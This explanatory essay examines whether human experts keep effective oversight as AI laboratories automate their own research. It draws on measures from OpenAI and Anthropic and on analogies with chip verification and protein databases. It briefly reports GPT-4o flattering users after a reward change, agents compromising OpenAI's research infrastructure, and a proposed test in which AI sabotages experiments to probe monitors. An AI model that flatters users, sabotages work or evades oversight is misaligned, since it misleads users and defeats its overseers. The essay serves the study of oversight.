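# Whether experts remain in the loop when a field automates its own research

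## What staying in the loop means and how to tell

In a self-automating field, practitioners build or direct the systems that take over their work. Programmers built compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, and meteorologists built the computer models that now produce weather forecasts. AI research has become such a field. Researchers at the leading laboratories hand a growing share of their coding and experiments to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Part of this work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to tell whether they do. Errors in alignment research can carry over into the next models laboratories build, so it matters whether human experts can still find and act on them.

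People usually ask whether humans will stay "in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to three settings. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that trains the model. A single change to an AI system can affect these three roles very differently.

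### Four roles in one change

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to prompts, the training system scores them with a weighted set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

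An engineer could be involved in a change like this by writing the new reward signal, by reviewing a version that a colleague or an AI agent wrote, by watching a dashboard during training with the power to halt the run, or by signing off on the release of the finished model.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such roles by what the person causes. They define a person as in the loop, or a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or a switch, if the process runs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. The signatory and a reviewer whose approval the change needs are both gates, and so is the author until an agent does the writing. The engineer at the dashboard is a switch. An engineer who first hears of the new signal from the release notes is out of the loop, because the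 process neither waits for them nor leaves them time to act.

Switches also differ in timing. An engineer who reads the logs once a week can correct the next training run but not the one in the logs. Another engineer may set limits in advance, such as a cap on the weight of user ratings, and revise the cap after seeing the results. Baum and Laux expect this kind of advance control to still work where agents act too fast for anyone to watch.

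In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop is the default today, and many expected a shift to on-the-loop supervision. One described plans in the energy industry to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. Supervising can be harder than taking part, because a supervisor has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

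A gate doesn't guarantee oversight either, since someone who clicks "approve" on every change is in the loop by the causal definition but oversees nothing. The question about AI research therefore needs a stricter definition, under which experts are in the loop if they can understand a piece of work and change or stop it before it takes effect. Both gates and switches can meet or fail that standard.

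Oversight in this sense differs from authorship. Someone who writes a reward signal knows it well but tends to check it against the same assumptions that went into it. Baum and Laux allow that one person can both run a process and oversee it, but they warn of conflicts of interest and lost distance, and they suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. An overseer need not have written any of the code, so knowing that AI writes most of a laboratory's code is not enough to tell whether people oversee it.

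Legal responsibility is a separate matter, because a company can make a signatory answerable for a release without giving them the time or information to judge it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm but lack the means to prevent it. Overseers seem to notice when they lack control. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less of a cause of the crash, than overseers who had one. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that, under this wording, a perfunctory human approval could be enough to avoid the restriction. The EU's AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems, requiring that people can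 oversee them effectively.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines what "effectively" means. It starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know of the risk and the action), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). The paper defines an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

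Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer who can only watch lacks it. So does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched. The testers could report a concern but could not hold the release. (They had not identified flattery as the problem, so their knowledge was incomplete too.)

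A lack of causal power also affects how people do the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, but the course team used the comments to update the model only once. The researchers' redesign of the interface made the task more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot compensate when an overseer's comments don't affect what the system does. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common the problem is, though any laboratory that collects comments and seldom acts on them would have the same problem.

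Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Experts can lose it when the system's record leaves out too much. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Those figures cover public releases, and a laboratory's own staff may see more. Too much information also causes problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who receive an agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than they can review them.

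A summary makes the volume of material manageable, but a reviewer who relies on it may lose their independence. Baum and Laux propose testing for independence by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A researcher fails this test if they know a training run only through an agent's account and have no way to check that account.

Self-control covers attention as well as freedom of action. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. With AI agents, the problem is more often repetition. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue".

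The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other legitimate interests. A release manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not want to reduce the risk. Accountability rules can also undermine this condition. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may let a bad output pass if they doubt they can justify the override.

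All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. They also describe a single person, whereas a laboratory spreads oversight across many people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a real-time layer that checks individual outputs, a systemic layer that watches for patterns and redesigns the system, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. Knowledge and power can then end up with different people, as at OpenAI, where the testers were suspicious but others had the authority. Distributed oversight depends on whether a concern reaches the people who can act on it and whether they give it enough weight.

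### Telling the outcomes apart

An organisation chart does not show whether the four conditions hold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out. An auditor can work through a checklist, confirming for example that the overseer received training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can run experiments in which they watch overseers at work and record whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an arrangement can pass one and still not work. Experiments give direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results may not transfer to another setting.

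Airports have run a version of the experiment daily. *Threat Image Projection*, from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that projects images of guns and explosives onto X-ray pictures of real carry-on bags to test whether the officer detects them. A laboratory could similarly plant a bug in training code or a fabricated figure in an agent's report, then remove the error before it did any harm. Because the testers know where the errors are, they can count how many the reviewers find. If the managers who receive the objections don't know which errors are planted, the exercise also tests whether objections change decisions.

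The share of serious errors that human review stops depends on three quantities. Coverage, *c*, is the share of changes that a person examines. Theer two are *d*, the chance that a reviewer detects a serious error in a change they examine, and *e*, the chance that the resulting objection stops or corrects the change. If serious errors are spread evenly over the changes, review stops a share *c* × *d* × *e* of those errors. A laboratory that examines half of its changes, detects 80% of the serious errors in that half and acts on 90% of the objections stops 36% of all serious errors. A laboratory that requires a reviewer's signature on every change, but whose reviewers detect only 5% of serious errors, stops 4.5% if it also acts on 90% of the objections.

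These quantities give observable signs for three possible outcomes:

- Oversight persists if people go on detecting planted errors and their objections change decisions.
- Oversight erodes if detection or coverage falls over time.
- Oversight is nominal if approvals continue while detection is poor or objections have no effect.

Erosion is a trend that can end in a state of nominal oversight. Reading a smaller share of the work need not be harmful if reviewers pick out the riskiest changes, so it helps to measure the errors that get through as well as the share that people read.

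The measurements can mislead. A reviewer who rejects everything detects every planted error, so testers must count false alarms too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors look at rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on each review, but adds that a high correction rate alone does not show good oversight. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who find every crude bug may still miss a subtle flaw in an experiment's design. For some research, nobody knows what the important errors look like. Without measurements, though, people can only assume that review works. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or else to state openly as an assumption.

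By these tests, the GPT-4o release failed before launch and partly succeeded afterwards. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and its testers' doubts did not change the decision to launch. After the release, staff monitored usage for two days, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began a full rollback on the Monday, but users had been talking to the faulty model in the meantime. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The pause is good evidence of causal power at the top of the organisation but weaker evidence of detection, because a security breach is much easier to notice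 than a flawed experiment.

### The argument from history

AI laboratories have used capable research agents too briefly for a trend in oversight to be clear. Programming, chip design and weather forecasting began automating their own work earlier and have records that go back decades, and each bears on a different part of the problem. Hardly any programmers still read the machine code that compilers produce. Chip engineers used software to produce ever larger designs and then had to establish that the designs worked. In weather forecasting, the next day's weather shows whether a forecaster's correction to the computer's forecast improved it. Aviation and medicine did not automate their own research and are relevant only to the loss of skill, which researchers have measured best in those fields.

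The argument from these fields to AI has three premises:

1. Past self-automating fields resemble AI research in the respects that decide whether oversight lasts.
2. What happened to oversight in those fields had causes that one can identify.
3. The same causes are at work in AI laboratories now.

If all three hold, AI research should tend towards the outcomes those causes produced before. The first premise is disputed. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They write that some observers regard AI research tools as mundane, like the programming languages that replaced machine code, while others see the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. The workshop's discussions supported the view that human oversight would probably decline as automation grew, because the research would yield fewer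 results that people can read and competition would leave less time to review them.

The second premise rests on a handful of cases that people chose knowing how they turned out. Compilers, for example, come to mind because they worked. A field where automated work went wrong unnoticed may have left little to study. Even a well-documented case allows several explanations. Compilers follow fixed rules, programmers have used them for decades, and a language's definition states what correct output is. Any of these might explain why programmers could stop checking the output, but one case isn't enough to tell which. Comparing three fields helps somewhat, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

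The older tools also differed from AI agents in ways that matter for oversight. Ding and colleagues point out that these tools usually had a built-in way to check their work. The "Robot Scientist" programme in yeast genetics logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, and automated machine learning searched a limited set of options for a result that a computer could score. Agents based on language models can take on much more open-ended questions, often without any such check.

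A more basic difference is in who sets the goals. A compiler cannot decide which program is worth writing, and a weather model does not choose what to forecast, but agents have begun to make some decisions of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods against ten known faults in AI models, such as deception. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, and the best of the agents' methods beat the researchers'. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The agents chose the methods, but people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks. OpenAI likewise reports that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its coding agents'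 output.

For now, the parallel with earlier fields holds on this point, but it depends on people setting the goals, and the laboratories are working to change that. If agents come to set the goals as well, the history of those fields will probably be too optimistic a guide. A programmer who never reads machine code still decides what the program is for, and no record from programming, forecasting or chip design covers experts who have given up that decision too.

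## How much of AI research AI now does

Writing code is one job in an AI laboratory, and choosing which idea deserves a month of computing time is another. Agents have taken over the first much faster than the second, so a single figure for "how automated" AI research is can mislead. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks. Its model is O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations task by task and that economists use to study automation. Epoch AI groups the tasks into six phases:

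- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, evaluations, hardware and the serving of models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

It also rates each task by how much of it current AI does.

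| Rating | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for look-ups or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
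| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's researchers assigned the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective. They also warn that AI might one day make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover.

### Who does the work at each stage

Building is the most automated phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that other software generated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin,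 Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts the share at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People still say what the code should do, and they direct and review the work, though an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too.

Agents also do much of the work of keeping experiments running. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, researchers seem to ask colleagues for this kind of help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels and attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours have declined, and one team has ended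 its sessions. Asking an agent saves time, but colleagues can also learn from such requests what is going wrong elsewhere. An Anthropic employee called each favour asked of Claude instead of a person "a lost bid for human collaboration".

In the design phase, how people and AI divide the work depends on how well someone has specified the problem. Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these figures are weak evidence about the speed of real training runs, but they do show how well agents now search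 for a method once the goal is fixed. In one AI safety study, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and agents designed every experiment.

The evidence on analysis is mixed. AI agents can reliably rerun published work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic thinks people are still better at deciding which results to trust, but the people deciding increasingly see the results through AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that his colleagues are coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code.

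Less is known about communication. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them between January and August 2026, with notable rises in technical help and monitoring runs. Epoch AI suggests that some communication tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos summarising key findings. An overseer who relied on those memos would then need another source of information.

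People have kept most control over deciding what to do. OpenAI's evidence includes the minimal share of agents' text that goes on high-level planning, but text share is an imperfect measure of who makes the decisions. A decision to scale up a training method can fit in one sentence, while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines, so planning would take up little of the text even if researchers took the agents' advice on every important choice. More directly, Anthropic reports that large gaps persist between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. It also reports that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation, which is a smaller decision.

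### What the companies counted

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, as of mid-August 2026. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and divided it into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts this at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the subagents that other agents start. Total agent runtime had been below total human labour until June.

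The ratio measures how long agents work, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output for each human day. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a useful experiment. The ratio can also understate output, because an agent may finish in one hour a task that would take a person all day. It doesn't describe a typical researcher either. The median member of the research organisation used a little over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

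In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached a goal set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition includes longer tasks than these, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The figures are more consistent with an assistant that someone checks on during the day than with one that works alone for a week.

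The same month, Anthropic published a broader set of measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale for the first. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the work, and that more than 90% is at the "collaborates" level or higher. If little of the work is fully autonomous, Claude "collaborates" on roughly two-thirds of it, doing large chunks while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

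A percentage of "work" depends on whether a laboratory counts tasks, staff hours or computing power. Deciding which model to train, for example, would make up a very different share under each. Anthropic also rated its own work, using a scale whose creators call their ratings subjective. The 26% is most useful as a baseline for later measurements by the same method. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1, which describes running time rather than the division of labour within tasks.

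### Why more output is not the same as faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have got round to before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of the fixes undone, so Claude did not save four years of anyone's time.

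Even a real eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only some parts get faster. If AI makes the work that takes up a share *p* of a project's time *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed. The rest of the time goes on things like waiting for computers, judging results and reviewing code.

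Staff surveys are meant to capture the whole effect, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It notes that respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate their gains.

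Surveys can err in the other direction. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a bigger sample and more finely graded answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

It is also unclear how much a fourfold gain per person would speed up the field. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that, if "productivity" means how many times faster each person works, a fivefold gain would be enough, and it puts the equivalent figure in a forecasting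 model by the AI Futures Project at around eightfold. The same survey answer could therefore mean that progress has hardly changed or that it has nearly doubled, depending on which estimate is right.

### An outside estimate of the pace

From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. This approach avoids having to convert code or hours into progress. METR's main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

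*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it does little to show whether research judgement has improved at the same rate.

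METR's findings support what the laboratories say about the human role. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public statement was also simpler than its private one. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the confidential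 version METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A reader of the public report would not have known how close these figures were to two.

### Success without understanding

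None of these measurements shows whether people understand the work they direct. The success rates come closest, but both companies use AI to produce them. OpenAI has an AI classifier judge whether its agents' sessions succeeded, and its charts leave out sessions the classifier could not judge. Those may well include the open-ended work that is hardest to oversee. Anthropic uses a Claude model, which judged that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI judge may miss the same flaws as the AI whose work it grades, and so count flawed work as a success.

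Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Users don't correct errors they fail to notice, so careless supervision can raise the measured success rate. Anthropic also reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude's code has certainly improved, and that probably explains much of the decline, but interventions would also decline if staff had stopped looking closely.

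A high rate of intervention doesn't prove understanding either. A researcher can tell an agent that a test still fails and ask it to try again without reading any of the code. Bodkin and colleagues make this point about both companies' figures. They add that Epoch AI's definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve the work but not to understand it. The 26% of Anthropic's work in that category could therefore include careful oversight, nominal oversight or both.

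Better evidence would come from tests like the planted errors that airport screeners face. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a test in which a laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage the laboratory's experiments and sees whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal emphasises automated monitors, so a laboratory could pass while its researchers understood very little.

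### How long people expect to keep deciding

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still choose research directions and judge the results, and both expect AI to take over more of this work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. In an essay that Kahn quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the hard part of automating AI research is to do it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

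Anthropic forecasts that people will stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and it thought the two were roughly equal by mid-2026. It expects people to go on choosing problems and judging when an approach has failed for longer, but suggests that AI might eventually acquire this "research taste" too. It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which requires little taste. Both companies sell these agents and have a commercial interest in describing them as capable. Still, the forecasts match how some of their staff already work. In July Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, where automatic reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. The company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude itself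 starts most of the agents.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because the company is uncertain about alignment, it must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This would slow the growth of capabilities to match the growth of oversight, provided that someone could measure both.

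Anthropic thinks the most likely of the futures it sketches is one in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. Even then, each person would have to steer far more work than before. At OpenAI's August ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day checking agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent ran.

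## When checking cannot keep pace with production

A researcher who has 19 minutes to check each hour of an agent's work can check some of it closely or skim all of it. Verification means establishing that a result is correct and fit for its use. A field has a verification bottleneck when checking, rather than production, limits how much work people can trust. Chip design and protein biology reached that point decades before AI research did. Chip companies paid for the extra checking, while protein databases published most of their entries without it.

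### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

When AI speeds up writing code but not checking it, checking can quickly come to take up most of the time. Under Amdahl's law, making a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast makes the whole job *S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a team spends 80 hours writing code and 20 hours checking it (*p* = 0.8), and AI then makes the writing eight times as fast (*s* = 8). Writing now takes 10 hours and checking still takes 20, so the job takes 30 hours instead of 100 and *S* is about 3.3. Checking has gone from 20% of the time to 67%. Even if writing took no time, the 20 hours of checking would remain, so the team could never work more than five times as fast.

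This calculation assumes that the team checks every line as carefully as before. The team could instead keep review hours the same and spend the other 80 hours writing. The table shows what 100 hours of work would produce in each case.

| | Before AI | With AI, same care per line | With AI, same reviewing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours writing | 80 | 33 | 80 |
| Hours checking | 20 | 67 | 20 |
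| Lines produced | 10,000 | 33,000 | 80,000 |
| Lines checked per hour | 500 | 500 | 4,000 |

In the last column, reviewers give each line an eighth of the attention. A manager who counts lines will prefer that column, because the count doesn't measure how well the lines were reviewed. The damage appears only in the share of serious errors that review stops, which falls because reviewers with eight times as much to read must either skip changes, lowering coverage, or skim them, lowering detection.

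AI-written code may also take more effort to check. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If checking took 12% longer in the example, the overall speedup would drop from 3.3 to 3.1.

### Chip design

Chip designers describe a circuit in a programming language made for hardware, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors. This automation helped designs grow from thousands of transistors to billions. Engineers can rarely repair a mistake in a finished chip, so the company has to correct the design, pay for new manufacturing masks and wait months for new chips. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million, mainly for replacing chips.

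Engineers can't test a circuit on every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Most verification is therefore simulation. Engineers run a software model of the circuit on chosen and random inputs, then compare the results with those of a reference model written separately from the same specification.

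Engineers judge whether they have simulated enough by measuring coverage, the share of the design's code and of a list of important situations that the tests have reached. Coverage shows where testing has been thin, but it can't reveal a situation that nobody thought to list. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input. Such proofs are often impractical for a whole chip, so engineers tend to use them on critical blocks. They also have to choose the right properties to prove.

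Computers run the tests, but people write the reference models and the lists of situations, and work out why a test failed. The industry had to hire more verification engineers to do this work. Wilson Research Group has surveyed chip projects every two years since 2010, first for Mentor Graphics and later for Siemens, which bought Mentor and sells verification software. *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2015) reports that verification took an average of 57% of project time in the 2014 survey, not far from the 67% in the example. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of verification engineers on a project grew by 12.5% a year, while the number of designers grew by 3.7%. An average project went from about five verification engineers for every eight designers to roughly equal numbers, and the designers themselves spent almost half their time on verification.

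All this checking still misses a lot. In the 2024 survey, only 14% of projects had a first chip that was good enough for production, down from 24% two years earlier and the lowest share in two decades of such surveys. Verification quality isn't the only factor, since designs have become more complex and some projects need a new version after the specification changes. Siemens also has a commercial interest in describing verification as hard. Engineers can further check the simulations by testing the first chips before the company sells them in quantity, but many results in AI research have no equivalent test.

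Chip companies pay for verification because an error costs them money, usually within months, and they can trace it to a particular design. A producer has less reason to pay for checking when someone else bears the cost of errors, or when that cost comes years later.

### Protein databases

A protein database records each protein's sequence (the order of its amino acids) and describes what the protein does. Sequencing machines produce sequences much faster than biologists can establish functions by experiment. Swiss-Prot, which dates from 1986, relies on expert curators who read the scientific literature and review each entry. By 1996 new sequences were arriving faster than the curators could handle, and the database's maintainers started TrEMBL, a supplement that software annotates. Both are now parts of UniProt, which marks Swiss-Prot entries as "reviewed" and TrEMBL entries as "unreviewed".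 Swiss-Prot grew from 540,000 entries in 2013 to about 570,000 in early 2025. TrEMBL had about 250 million by then, so curators had reviewed roughly one entry in 440 across the two.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the resulting errors. They took 37 enzyme families that were well characterised by experiment, collected the proteins that four databases assigned to them, and tested whether each sequence resembled the family's known members closely enough and had the amino acids that the family's reaction requires. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In TrEMBL and the two other databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups, or superfamilies, that the enzymes belonged to. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong.

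Most of the errors were overpredictions, in which a database named a specific reaction although the evidence supported only a more general description. Copying spreads such errors. Suppose software labels protein A with the wrong reaction. Protein B gets the same label because it resembles A, and protein C then gets it from B, though C may hardly resemble the protein used in the original experiment. A curator who later corrects A leaves the mistake in B and C unless the database recorded where their labels came from. Gilks, Audit and colleagues modeled this process mathematically in *Modeling the Percolation of Annotation Errors in a Database of Protein Sequences* (2002) and found that repeated copying can steadily lower a database's quality. In GenBank NR, one of the databases that Schnoes and colleagues examined, the error rate rose between 1993 and 2005.

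The enzymes in the study were hard to classify because closely related members of a superfamily can perform different reactions, so the error rates don't apply to TrEMBL as a whole. UniProt's curators also write rules that software applies to unreviewed entries, which lets one expert judgement cover thousands of proteins. Publishing unchecked entries let biologists use millions of sequences that would otherwise have waited indefinitely for a curator. The arrangement is defensible as long as readers look at the label and treat an unreviewed entry as a hypothesis, but it fails when someone builds on the entry without mentioning that it is unreviewed.

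### Code review at AI and software companies

Chan and colleagues describe the same problem in AI research as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that the research needs (oversight demand) and the oversight it gets. They treat oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available, separately because an organisation that could oversee its agents may decide that doing so costs too much.

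Automation can widen or narrow the gap between production and checking. Agents produce more code and more experiments per hour, so there is more to review, and faster progress can raise the stakes of each decision. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents leave extensive logs that can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways employees would not accept. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. The net effect is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues propose metrics for it, including how often AI-introduced errors get past review.

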